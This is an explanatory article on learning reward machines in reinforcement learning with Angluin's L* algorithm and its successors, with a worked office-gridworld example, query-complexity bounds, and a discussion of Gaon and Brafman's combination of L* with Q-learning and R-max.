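# Learning Reward Machines by Asking Queries: Angluin's L* in Reinforcement Learning

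## Reward machines and the problem of learning one

A reward machine is a small finite automaton that specifies the reward in a reinforcement learning problem. It reads a description of what happened at each step and outputs a reward. Its states keep track of earlier events, so it can express a task such as "fetch the mail, then the coffee, then go to the office", where entering the office earns a reward only after the agent has fetched the mail and then the coffee. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) presents them as a way for programmers to show an agent the structure of a reward function that would otherwise be a black box to it. Often, though, the agent isn't given the machine and sees only rewards, so it has to work out what produces them. One family of methods does this with L\*, an algorithm introduced in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*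 (Angluin, 1987) that learns an unknown automaton by asking questions about it.

### Rewards that depend on history

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a probability $p(s'|s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a,s')$ for that transition, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent looks for a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. "Markovian" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

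Many natural rewards break this assumption. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) describes a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody requested it earlier and has not yet received it. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, the robot cannot tell whether an order is outstanding. The reward is non-Markovian because it depends on history that the state omits. In recorded data, the same transition $(s,a,s')$ may then appear twice with different rewards, which *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) calls a reward conflict. This test assumes that rewards are not random, since noise would produce the same conflict. An agent that treats such a reward as Markovian averages the conflicting rewards. Depending on how often people ask for coffee and how much it costs to make, the robot may learn to make coffee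 always or never, regardless of what the user requests.

The cure is to add the missing information to the state. A reward machine is a compact way of doing so.

### What a reward machine is

A raw state, such as a pair of grid coordinates, usually contains far more detail than the reward depends on. The definition therefore starts from a finite set $\mathcal{P}$ of high-level events that the agent can detect. In the office gridworld of Toro Icarte and colleagues, an agent walks around a small building, and the events include picking up coffee, picking up the mail and reaching the office. A *label* is the set of events true at one step, and a *labelling function* $L: S \times A \times S \to 2^{\mathcal{P}}$ assigns a label to every transition. Most work on learning reward machines assumes the labelling function is given, but Hyde and Santos infer it from data, and *Active Reward Machine Inference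 From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) also treats it as unknown.

A reward machine is then a tuple $(U, u_0, \Sigma, \delta, \rho)$:

- $U$ is a finite set of states, and $u_0 \in U$ is the start state;
- $\Sigma = 2^{\mathcal{P}}$ is the set of labels, which serve as the input letters;
- $\delta: U \times \Sigma \to U$ is the transition function;
- $\rho: U \times \Sigma \to \mathbb{R}$ gives the reward output.

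Automata theorists call this a Mealy machine, an automaton whose output depends on its state and the letter it is reading. Toro Icarte and colleagues call it a "simple" reward machine, because their general definition lets each state output a whole reward function instead of a number. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "finite reward automaton" when the set of possible rewards is finite.

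In this example, the events are m (the agent picks up mail), c (it picks up coffee) and o (it reaches the office). The machine gives a reward of 1 when m, c and o have occurred in that order, then returns to its start state. Any event that does not advance this sequence gives a reward of 0 and leaves the machine in its current state. Each cell below shows the next state and the reward.

| State | m | c | o |
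|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (start, waiting for mail) | $u_1$, 0 | $u_0$, 0 | $u_0$, 0 |
| $u_1$ (has mail, waiting for coffee) | $u_1$, 0 | $u_2$, 0 | $u_1$, 0 |
| $u_2$ (has both, waiting for the office) | $u_2$, 0 | $u_2$, 0 | $u_0$, 1 |

Strictly speaking, the letters are the sets {m}, {c} and {o}. There is also an empty label for steps on which nothing happens. It doesn't change the state and gives no reward, so the table omits it.

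A *trace* is a finite sequence of labels together with the rewards received along it. On the labels m, o, c, o, o, the machine passes through $u_1$, $u_1$, $u_2$, $u_0$, $u_0$ and outputs rewards 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Only the second of the three o's yields a reward. The sequence c, m, o yields no reward because c comes before m.

Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a reward machine with one state can express any Markovian reward, provided that the machine may output reward functions. With more states, it can express any reward that depends on the history only through a finite set of regular expressions, which allows for sequences, loops and conditions. It cannot express a reward that depends on an unbounded count, such as how many times the agent has visited a state. Xu and colleagues prove that when episodes have bounded length, any reward function with finitely many values can be encoded by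 a finite machine. But their proof gives every time step of every possible trajectory its own state, so the machine may be enormous, and reward machines are attractive to learn only when a small one exists.

### Q-learning once the machine is known

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimates $q(s,a)$ of the discounted reward that follows if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on. After each step the algorithm moves one entry towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

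$$q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a')\bigr],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With a Markovian reward the estimates lead to an optimal policy in the limit, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. In the office example they do not settle on anything useful. Stepping through the office door pulls the same entry towards 1 after a proper round of mail and coffee, and towards 0 the rest of the time.

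If the agent knows the machine, it can run it alongside the environment and always know the current machine state $u$. The *product MDP* has pairs $(s,u)$ as its states. Its transition probabilities are

$$p'\bigl((s',u')\,|\,(s,u),a\bigr) = \begin{cases} p(s'|s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta(u, L(s,a,s')),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and its reward is $\rho(u, L(s,a,s'))$. That reward depends only on the current pair and the transition out of it, so it is Markovian, and ordinary Q-learning applies with one more index in the table:

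$$q(s,u,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,q(s,u,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',u',a')\bigr].$$

The table now has three entries for stepping through the office door, one for each machine state, and only the entry for $u_2$ has an immediate reward of 1. But the table is three times as large, so a grid of 100 cells with four actions needs 1,200 entries instead of 400.

The machine also partly offsets this by letting the agent learn more from each step. Suppose the agent walks into the office in state $u_0$ and earns nothing. The same walk in $u_2$ would have earned 1, and the agent can work this out from the machine without repeating the walk. After every real step, a method that Toro Icarte and colleagues call CRM (counterfactual experiences for reward machines) computes what would have happened in each machine state and feeds all of these experiences to Q-learning. Tabular Q-learning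 with CRM still converges to an optimal policy.

### When the machine is unknown

All of this assumes that the agent knows $\delta$ and $\rho$. When it has to learn the machine, it still sees the labels and a reward after each step, but it doesn't know the machine's states or how many there are.

*Passive learning* infers an automaton from traces already collected. Suppose the log contains the trace o with reward 0 and the trace m, c, o with rewards 0, 0, 1. A two-state machine that gives reward 1 for o whenever c has come before explains both traces, and a learner that prefers small machines may well propose it. *Active learning* chooses which sequences to try, so an active learner can test this machine by producing c, o. The machine predicts a reward of 1 for o, but the learner receives 0, so the machine is wrong. A passive learner gets this evidence only if the log already contains that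 trace.

Two classical results show how much this can matter. The first is from Gold (1978), who shows in *Complexity of Automaton Identification from Given Data* that it is NP-complete to decide, given some data and a number $k$, whether an automaton with at most $k$ states agrees with all of the data. An algorithm that always answers in time polynomial in the size of the data therefore exists only if P = NP. Gold worked with a variant of Mealy machines that gives only the last output for each string. An agent sees a reward at every step, but this extra information does not help in the worst case. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026) prove in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* that the problem stays NP-complete for Mealy machines even when the data are the complete inputs and outputs of a single run, with only two input letters and two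 outputs.

A proof by Zhang, retold by Dumitru and colleagues, shows where the difficulty comes from. It turns every vertex and every edge of a graph into an input letter. For each edge, the data contain two strings, one endpoint followed by the edge and the other endpoint followed by the edge, with opposite outputs at the end. Neighbouring vertices must therefore lead the automaton into different states, while vertices with no edge between them may share a state. An automaton with $K+1$ states can fit the data if and only if $K$ colours are enough to colour the graph without giving two neighbours the same colour, and graph colouring is NP-complete. Someone fitting a reward machine to a log faces a similar problem, because they must work out which histories can share a state without contradicting any reward in the log.

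Accepting a fairly small machine instead of the smallest does not make the problem much easier. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a consistent automaton whose size is at most a fixed power of the smallest one's size. Pitt and Warmuth proved this for general samples in 1993, and Dumitru and colleagues extend it to Mealy machines and data from several complete runs.

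The second result covers learners that may output any hypothesis a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, not just an automaton. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1989) studies PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in which the learner receives random examples from an unknown distribution and must, with high probability, produce a hypothesis that makes few errors on that same distribution. A polynomial-time algorithm that learned finite automata in this sense could break the RSA cryptosystem, even if its predictions were only slightly better than coin flips. Seeing a reward at every step again doesn't help, because the hard automata accept only strings of one fixed length, so the corresponding reward machines output 0 until the last letter.

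Both are worst-case results. Passive methods can work well in practice, and Gaon and Brafman test one alongside L\*. Some polynomial-time algorithms even find the smallest automaton when the sample contains the right distinguishing strings. A learner that can make queries can seek out those strings itself. In the journal version of their paper, Kearns and Valiant point out that their theorem, together with Angluin's algorithm, proves that membership queries add to a learner's power.

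### Angluin's teacher, and the environment in its place

Angluin's learner, L\*, works with a teacher who knows the automaton and answers two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the learner asks whether a sequence belongs to the automaton's language or, for a reward machine, what reward the sequence earns. In an *equivalence query*, the learner presents its current *hypothesis*, a complete machine, and asks whether it is correct. The teacher either says yes or returns a *counterexample*, a sequence for which the hypothesis gives the wrong output. Using both kinds of query, L\* finds the smallest correct automaton in time polynomial in the number of its states and the length of the longest counterexample.

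Neither kind of query is enough by itself. Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, recalls an argument about passwords. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 for a single secret sequence of ten letters from {m, c, o} and 0 for everything else. The machine needs only about a dozen states, but there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ candidate sequences, and each failed membership query rules out only one. Agents trained on very sparse rewards face a similar problem. A single equivalence query with the hypothesis "always 0" would return the password as a counterexample. Equivalence queries alone also fail, though this was an open question until Angluin's paper. An unhelpful teacher can always choose a counterexample on which nearly all the remaining candidates agree, so each answer eliminates only a small fraction of them.

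In reinforcement learning the environment has to take the place of this teacher, which makes queries harder to answer. To learn the reward for the sequence m, c, o, the agent must reach the mail, then the coffee, then the office, with no other event along the way. Gaon and Brafman observe that one membership query can take many attempts when actions have random effects.

Some label sequences can never be produced, however many times the agent tries. A sequence is *attainable* if the environment can produce it with positive probability within one episode, which is essentially the definition Xu and colleagues use. Suppose a corridor has the office at one end, where the agent starts, the mail room in the middle and the coffee machine at the far end. The agent must pass through the mail room to get to the coffee, so the sequence c, o never occurs and a membership query about it has no answer.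 In this corridor, a two-state machine that gives a reward for o after c gives the same rewards as the three-state machine in the table on every attainable sequence, so no experiment can distinguish them. The agent can use either machine to earn reward, but "the correct machine" can only mean correct on attainable sequences.

The equivalence query is the most troublesome part. When rewards are deterministic, a reward that contradicts the hypothesis is a valid counterexample. But a long stretch without contradictions doesn't prove the hypothesis correct, because the next episode may contradict it. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, to separate two properties of a teacher that the usual definition combines: it returns only genuine counterexamples, and it confirms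 only correct hypotheses. The first property is enough to prove that L\* terminates and that its result is never larger than the smallest correct automaton. The proof that the result is correct also needs the second property, which an environment lacks. Methods that learn from an environment therefore replace the missing confirmation with some search for counterexamples, and when that search finds none, the learner may be left with a machine that is too small and wrong.

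## How L* builds a reward machine, step by step

Angluin designed L\* for a teacher who answers every query correctly, and the algorithm is easiest to follow in that setting. The unknown machine is the three-state office machine, which rewards o after m and then c. The learner starts with only the labels m, c and o.

The original algorithm learns automata that only accept or reject strings, so every answer to a membership query is yes or no. To learn reward machines, Xu and colleagues keep the yes/no answers and change the alphabet. Their automaton reads pairs of a label and a reward, and accepts a sequence of pairs if the reward machine outputs those rewards for those labels. The office machine becomes an automaton with four states, including a sink for wrong pairs, and six letters, because each of the three labels can come with a reward of 0 or 1.

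A more direct approach is to keep the labels as letters and store rewards in the learner's table. *Reverse Engineering Enhanced State Models of Black Box Software Components* (Shahbaz, 2008) and *Efficient Inference of Mealy Machines* (van Heerdt, 2014) both describe L\* in this form.

### The observation table

L\* keeps the answers to its membership queries in an *observation table*. The rows stand for histories, and the columns are continuations that the learner tries after each history. The table has three ingredients:

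- a set $S$ of prefixes, which contains the empty sequence $\varepsilon$ and, along with any sequence, all of that sequence's own prefixes;
- a set $E$ of non-empty suffixes, which at the start contains each single label;
- a cell $T(s,e)$ for each row $s$ and column $e$, which holds the last reward on the sequence $s$ followed by $e$.

The upper part of the table has one row for each prefix in $S$. The lower part has a row for each sequence $sa$, where $s$ is in $S$ and $a$ is a label, unless that sequence is already in the upper part. The list of rewards in the row of $s$ is written $row(s)$.

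If two histories have different rows, some continuation ends in a different reward depending on which history it follows, so the histories must lead to different states of the machine. If their rows are equal, the histories may lead to the same state, or the table may lack a column that would separate them.

The table has to satisfy two conditions before the learner can turn it into a machine. First, it must be *closed*, which means that every row in the lower part equals some row in the upper part. Otherwise some transition would lead to a state that the hypothesis doesn't have. If a row has no match, the learner moves it to the upper part and adds its one-label extensions to the lower part.

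The table is *consistent* if, whenever two upper rows satisfy $row(s) = row(s')$, $row(sa) = row(s'a)$ for every label $a$. Otherwise the learner would treat $s$ and $s'$ as one state with two different successors on the same label $a$. Some suffix $e$ then gives different rewards after $sa$ and $s'a$, so the learner adds $ae$ as a new column, which separates $s$ from $s'$.

A closed and consistent table defines a hypothesis:

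- the states are the different rows in the upper part, and the start state is $row(\varepsilon)$;
- the transition function is $\delta(row(s), a) = row(sa)$;
- the reward is $\rho(row(s), a) = T(s,a)$.

The learner fills the table with membership queries, repairs it until it is closed and consistent, and submits the resulting hypothesis in an equivalence query. If the query returns a counterexample, the learner adds it and all its prefixes to $S$, fills in the missing cells and repeats the process.

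### Learning the office machine

Sequences are written without commas, so mco means m, then c, then o. At first $S$ contains only $\varepsilon$, and the columns are the three labels.

| Part | Row | m | c | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| upper | $\varepsilon$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lower | m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lower | c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lower | o | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No sequence of one or two labels earns a reward, so every cell is 0. The table is closed because all the lower rows equal $row(\varepsilon)$, and it is consistent because there is only one upper row. The hypothesis has one state and always predicts a reward of 0.

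The teacher rejects it and returns the counterexample mco, whose last reward is 1. The learner adds m, mc and mco to $S$ and their extensions to the lower part of the table.

| Part | Row | m | c | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| upper | $\varepsilon$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| upper | m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| upper | mc | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| upper | mco | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lower | c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lower | o | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lower | mm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
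| lower | mo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lower | mcm | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| lower | mcc | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| lower | mcom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lower | mcoc | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lower | mcoo | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This table is closed but not consistent. The rows of $\varepsilon$ and m are equal, which would mean that picking up the mail makes no difference. But appending c to each gives different rows, 0, 0, 0 for c and 0, 0, 1 for mc. They differ in column o, so the learner puts c in front of o and adds the suffix co.

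| Part | Row | m | c | o | co | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| upper | $\varepsilon$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $u_0$ |
| upper | m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $u_1$ |
| upper | mc | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | $u_2$ |
| upper | mco | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $u_0$ |
| lower | c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $u_0$ |
| lower | o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $u_0$ |
| lower | mm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $u_1$ |
| lower | mo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $u_1$ |
| lower | mcm | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | $u_2$ |
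| lower | mcc | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | $u_2$ |
| lower | mcom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $u_1$ |
| lower | mcoc | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $u_0$ |
| lower | mcoo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $u_0$ |

The upper part now has three different rows. The rows of $\varepsilon$ and mco are still equal, and so are the rows of their extensions on every label, so the table is consistent. It is also closed. For example, to find where o leads from the state of mc, the learner looks up the row of mco, which equals $row(\varepsilon)$, so the machine returns to its start state. The cell in row mc and column o gives the reward of 1 for that transition. The learner finds the other eight transitions in the same way. The result is exactly the office machine, so the second equivalence query succeeds.

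### How many queries that took

The final table has 13 rows and 4 columns, but the learner needs only 48 different sequences to fill its 52 cells, because four cells in column co repeat a sequence from column o. For instance, row $\varepsilon$ with suffix co and row c with suffix o both give the sequence co. The other three repeated sequences are mco, mcco and mcoco.

An agent that sees its reward at every step needs even fewer runs. When it produces m, c, c, o, it learns the last reward of m, mc, mcc and mcco. Nine runs of two labels each therefore fill the 12 cells of the first table. The second table has 27 new cells, but six of the sequences are prefixes of others, so 21 runs are enough. Column co then takes nine more runs, one for each sequence the learner hasn't seen. The total is 39 runs, if the learner remembers every reward and starts with the longest sequences each time it extends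 the table.

The choice of starting columns also affects how many sequences the learner queries. Van Heerdt follows a suggestion by Steffen and colleagues and starts with no columns. The learner then asks for the rewards on single labels only where it needs them to build the hypothesis, and adds a column only to separate two prefixes that behave differently. On the office machine, this version ends up with just the columns o and co, and queries 30 different sequences instead of 48.

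With three labels the saving is small. But a label is a set of events, so ten events allow up to 1,024 labels. A first table with one column per label would have 1,025 rows and more than a million cells, whereas van Heerdt's version can propose its first hypothesis after 1,024 queries. The algorithm in *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (2025) handles very large alphabets another way. It starts by learning a machine over a small set of "essential" letters and enlarges the set when an equivalence query shows that it is too small.

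### Why the machine is minimal and the counterexamples are few

If a machine agrees with every cell of a closed and consistent table, two prefixes with different rows must lead it to different states, because some suffix earns different rewards after them. The machine therefore has at least as many states as there are different rows in the upper part of the table, and the hypothesis has exactly that many. Angluin also proved that the hypothesis agrees with the whole table, and that any other machine of the same size that agrees with the table is the hypothesis with its states renamed. The proof carries over to Mealy machines.

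The true machine also agrees with the table, so no hypothesis can have more states than the smallest correct machine, which has $n$ states. A correct hypothesis therefore has exactly $n$ states.

This also limits how many wrong hypotheses the learner can propose. A counterexample adds a cell that contradicts the old hypothesis, so the new one must be different. The new hypothesis still agrees with all the old cells, and the old hypothesis was the only machine of its size that did, so the new one must be larger. The number of states starts at 1 or more, grows with every counterexample and can't exceed $n$, so at most $n-1$ equivalence queries can fail. The office machine could have needed two counterexamples, but mco alone revealed both missing states.

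The learner needs to see the counterexample. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (Wissmann, 2026) proves that if the teacher only says "no" to a wrong hypothesis and the alphabet has two or more letters, no learner can manage with a number of queries polynomial in $n$. The proof extends the password argument by showing that a "no" to a hypothesis, like a failed membership query, rules out at most one candidate. Wissmann checked the proof in Agda, a programming language that, like Lean, lets a computer verify proofs.

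### Worst-case bounds and long counterexamples

Two more quantities appear in the bounds on membership queries. Let $k$ be the number of labels and $\ell$ the length of the longest counterexample. Muzammil Shahbaz counts the cells of the largest table that L\* could build. Repairs for closedness add at most $n-1$ prefixes to the initial one, and each of the at most $n-1$ counterexamples adds at most $\ell$ more, so

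$$|S| \le n + \ell(n-1).$$

Each prefix has $k$ extensions. The columns start with the $k$ labels, and repairs for consistency add at most $n-1$ more. Altogether the table has at most

$$\bigl(n + \ell(n-1)\bigr)(1+k)(k+n-1)$$

cells, which is $O(k^2 n\ell + k\ell n^2)$. For the office machine, where all three quantities equal 3, this gives 180 cells, compared with the 52 it actually took.

The factor $\ell$ is a serious problem when counterexamples are long. Muzammil Shahbaz points out that random testing tends to produce long sequences that visit the same states repeatedly. With three labels, a counterexample of 1,000 steps can add about 3,000 rows to the table, even if it reveals only one new state.

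Ron Rivest and Robert Schapire found in 1993 that one well-chosen suffix of the counterexample is enough. Write the counterexample as $a_1 a_2 \dots a_\ell$, cut off at the first wrong prediction. For each position $i$, run the hypothesis on the first $i$ labels and let $s_i$ be the prefix in the upper part that represents the state it reaches. The learner can then replace the first $i$ labels by $s_i$ and ask for the last reward of

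$$s_i\, a_{i+1} \dots a_\ell.$$

At $i=0$ nothing has changed, so the answer is the true reward, which contradicts the hypothesis. At $i=\ell-1$ only the last label is left. The hypothesis took its prediction from the table cell for this query, so the answer matches the prediction. Somewhere in between, the answer must change from contradicting the prediction to matching it. The learner tests the middle position, keeps the half that must contain the change, and repeats.

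Suppose the change happens between $i$ and $i+1$. The hypothesis treats $s_i a_{i+1}$ and $s_{i+1}$ as the same state, but the remaining suffix $a_{i+2}\dots a_\ell$ yields a different reward after each. The learner adds this suffix as a column. The row of $s_i a_{i+1}$ then no longer matches any upper row, so the row moves up and $s_i a_{i+1}$ becomes a new state. For a counterexample of 1,000 steps, the search takes about ten queries.

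On the office machine, the counterexample is mco and the first hypothesis has one state, represented by $\varepsilon$. At position 0, the sequence mco earns 1. At position 1, replacing m with $\varepsilon$ gives co, which earns 0, a value already known from the first table. Because the two rewards differ, the learner adds the suffix co as a column. The row of m then moves up, followed by the row of mc. The final table has 10 rows instead of 13, and filling it takes 37 different sequences and 27 runs, down from 48 and 39.

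All the upper rows now differ from one another, so the table can't become inconsistent. But the method adds a suffix without adding that suffix's own suffixes, and the proof that a hypothesis agrees with its table depends on having them. The next hypothesis may therefore make the same mistake on the old counterexample, or contain two states that behave identically. Van Heerdt shows that a small change to the algorithm avoids using equivalence queries on such non-minimal hypotheses. Isberner and Steffen (2014) remark in *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning* that the binary search is tricky to implement and that people have sometimes disputed its correctness.

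Muzammil Shahbaz proposes a variant that avoids this problem. It removes the longest prefix of the counterexample that already labels a row, then adds every suffix of the rest as a column. For mco, that prefix is m, which leaves co. On a four-state example with two letters and a counterexample of length 7, the variant reduces the table from 85 cells to 54. Shahbaz and Roland Groz published the method in 2009 in *Inferring Mealy Machines*, where experiments on a large set of machines confirmed the gain.

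The bounds for the different learners are:

| Learner | Type of automaton | Membership queries, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| L\*, adding all prefixes as rows | accept/reject | $O(k\ell n^2)$ |
| L\*, adding all prefixes as rows | Mealy | $O(k^2 n\ell + k\ell n^2)$ |
| Shahbaz's variant, adding suffixes as columns | Mealy | $O(k^2 n + k\ell n^2)$ |
| L\* with Rivest and Schapire's binary search | accept/reject | $O(kn^2 + n\log \ell)$ |
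| Kearns and Vazirani's discrimination tree | accept/reject | $O(kn^3 + n\ell)$ |
| L# | Mealy | $O(kn^2 + n\log \ell)$ |

*Online Learning of non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2021), which uses L\* to learn reward machines, quotes the bound for Shahbaz's variant as $O(k^2 + k\ell n^2)$. The first term should be $k^2 n$, because a table with $n$ upper rows and all their extensions has at least $kn+1$ rows, and a column for each label gives it more than $k^2 n$ cells.

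### Discrimination trees, TTT and L#

L* fills every column for every row of its observation table, even when one or two cells would identify the state. Later learners avoid much of this work by storing query answers differently. Kruger's *How to handle long counterexamples* distinguishes learners that use observation tables, those that use discrimination trees, and L#, which works directly on a tree of everything it has observed.

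Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani introduced the discrimination tree in 1994. Its inner nodes are suffixes and its leaves are states. A tree for the office machine could have o at the root. To find out which state a history leads to, the learner asks for the reward of that history followed by o. If the answer is 1, the state is $u_2$. If it is 0, the learner moves down to a node with the suffix co, where 1 means $u_1$ and 0 means $u_0$. The learner identifies the state with one or two queries, whereas a full row of the table has four cells.

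Their bound is still no better than that of L\* with binary search. The original algorithm may build $n$ hypotheses, each with $kn$ transitions to sort through a tree up to $n$ levels deep, which gives the term $kn^3$. It also works through each counterexample step by step, which adds the term $n\ell$. TTT, which Malte Isberner, Falk Howar and Bernhard Steffen introduced in 2014, keeps the discrimination tree but replaces long suffixes left over from counterexamples with shorter ones. Its bound is $O(kn^2 + n\log\ell)$, and its queries tend to be shorter.

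*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) introduces L#, which has the same bound but uses neither the table nor the discrimination tree. L# stores every run in an *observation tree*, in which each path from the root is a sequence the learner has tried, together with its rewards. Two histories are *apart* if the tree contains a continuation that earned different rewards after one than after the other. L# records only these differences, which no later observation can overturn, whereas L\* groups histories that look alike so far.

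The algorithm keeps a *basis* of histories that are all apart from one another, so each of them represents a different state. The *frontier* consists of their one-label extensions outside the basis. For each frontier history, the learner tracks which basis histories it might still be equivalent to, and acts as follows:

- If a frontier history is apart from the whole basis, it represents a new state and joins the basis.
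- If the learner has not yet tried some label after a basis history, it tries it.
- If a frontier history still has two candidates, the learner tries the continuation that separates them, which rules out at least one.
- If every frontier history has exactly one candidate, the learner builds the hypothesis and makes an equivalence query.

When L# receives a counterexample, it uses a binary search much like Rivest and Schapire's to find the frontier history that it matched with the wrong state.

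On the office machine, L# tries m, c and o and proposes the same one-state hypothesis as L\*. After the counterexample mco, it queries co and gets 0. The continuation co earns 1 after m but 0 from the start, so m is added to the basis, and the history mc soon follows. Eight queries are enough to find all three states and try every label from each. With a favourable order, nine more identify the seven frontier histories. The total is 17 runs, compared with 27 for L\* with binary search and 39 with the original treatment of counterexamples.

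Wissmann proves an upper bound for L# with all the constants written out. The algorithm needs at most

$$(k+1)\,n\,(n+1) + (n+1)\lceil \log_2 \ell \rceil + 1$$

queries, counting membership and equivalence queries together. For the office machine and a counterexample of length 3, that is 57. The bound holds even if each membership query returns only the last reward of the sequence. Wissmann also proves that any learner designed for such answers can use full reward sequences without needing more queries, though the worst-case bound for L# stays the same. Anthropic's Claude Fable model wrote some of the details of the L# proof in Agda.

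An agent that sees each reward as it arrives can also use it to choose the next step of the same run. A second version of L# by Vaandrager and colleagues does this with *adaptive distinguishing sequences*. In the office, the agent could try o after a frontier history. A reward of 1 would identify $u_2$. After a reward of 0, it could continue with c and then o. The first o leaves the machine in $u_0$ or $u_1$, whichever it was already in, so the last reward would tell these two apart. Once the observation tree contains the runs needed to recognise this pattern, one run is enough to identify any of the three states.

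Vaandrager and colleagues compared both versions of L# with TTT, the related algorithm ADT, and L\* using binary search. They ran each experiment 100 times on models of bank cards and of the network protocols SSH, TCP and TLS, with up to 66 states and 13 input letters. L\* sent the most input symbols during learning. Basic L# did no better than TTT or ADT, but the adaptive version was among the fastest on every model. L# needed between $kn$ and $4kn$ membership queries, far below the quadratic bound.

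These figures exclude the random testing used to find counterexamples. With the test sequences included, the totals for all the algorithms were close, probably because testing accounted for most of the symbols. The choice of learner may therefore matter less than how it searches for counterexamples.

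## Gaon and Brafman: L* combined with Q-learning and R-max

Angluin's learner gets its answers from a teacher, but a reinforcement learning agent has to find them by acting. At AAAI 2020, Gaon and Brafman presented an early attempt to use L\* to guide a reinforcement learner. They believed they were the first to study reinforcement learning with unknown non-Markovian rewards. Rens and colleagues made a similar claim for their own use of L\* the same year, and Xu and colleagues learned of Gaon and Brafman's paper while submitting their own.

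Gaon and Brafman compare four algorithms, each of which pairs L\* or a passive learner called EDSM with Q-learning or R-max. R-max builds a model of the environment and plans with it. All four keep their estimates in tables and assume deterministic rewards. Only the rewards depend on history. Ronca, Licks and De Giacomo (2022) point out in *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* that this is simpler than their own setting, where the transitions also depend on history.

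### Environment states as letters

Gaon and Brafman learn an automaton that accepts a history if it ends in a reward and rejects it otherwise, rather than learning a reward machine directly. Such an automaton cannot represent the size of a reward, so the agent learns a separate one for each kind of reward. The agent must be able to tell the kinds apart, even if two of them, such as those for bringing coffee and bringing tea, are the same size.

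The automaton reads environment states instead of labels, and each letter also records the agent's last action. Nobody has to supply a labelling function, but the alphabet grows with the size of the environment.

One of the two test environments is a 5×5 grid where a robot cleans two stains and puts two fruits in a basket. On a single map, the robot can be in any of 25 cells, each stain can be present or gone, and each fruit can be on the grid, held by the robot or in the basket. That gives 25 × 4 × 9 = 900 states and, with seven actions, up to 6,300 letters. Hand-written labels could describe the same rewards with a few events, such as "last stain cleaned" and "fruit picked". Rens and colleagues make the related point that an agent that can't recognise uneventful steps may have to learn a transition for every observation that doesn't matter.

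The number of queries grows with the alphabet, and most queries are about sequences of letters that cannot occur. The robot moves at most one cell at a time, and fewer than 20 of the 6,300 letters can come next from any state.

Impossible sequences can also make the automaton larger. Suppose a corridor has three cells, A, B and C, in that order. The robot starts in B and earns a reward for reaching A after visiting C. The sequence C, B, A earns the reward. The sequence C, A never happens because the robot can't skip B. If the learner records it as unrewarded, the histories C and C, B get different entries in the column for A, and L\* assigns them to different states. The two histories are equivalent under the reward rule, but the automaton must now also track the robot's position.

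### How the agent answers the queries

L\* decides which sequence to try next, while the reinforcement learning algorithm learns in the background from everything that happens. When L\* asks a membership query, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It starts a trial and performs the actions in the query for as long as the resulting states match.
2. If it completes the whole sequence, it tells L\* whether the sequence ended in a reward.
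3. If the trace deviates, it explores as usual until the trial ends, stores the trace and tries again.

In the pseudocode, this loop ends only when the agent succeeds, but in the implementation the agent gives up after $k$ failed attempts and tags the sequence as negative. This tag may be wrong if the sequence is possible but unlikely. Gaon and Brafman do not report the value of $k$.

To answer an equivalence query, the agent first searches its log for a trace that contradicts the hypothesis automaton. If it finds none, it continues to explore and learn with that automaton until a new trace contradicts it or time runs out.

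Each new hypothesis changes the product MDP, but the agent can reuse its old experience. With Q-learning, it resets its Q-table and replays the stored traces. The automaton is deterministic, so the agent can work out which automaton state it would have been in at every step.

R-max can reuse its whole transition model. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state and, until the count reaches a threshold, plans as if the action led to the highest possible reward. This optimism drives it to try everything. A new automaton doesn't change how the environment behaves, so if $u$ is the automaton state and $\delta$ the automaton's transition function, the new transition probabilities are

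$$p_{\text{new}}\bigl((s',\delta(u,s'))\,|\,(s,u),a\bigr) = p_{\text{old}}(s'|s,a).$$

If the automaton is right, the agent needs no further samples to plan with it.

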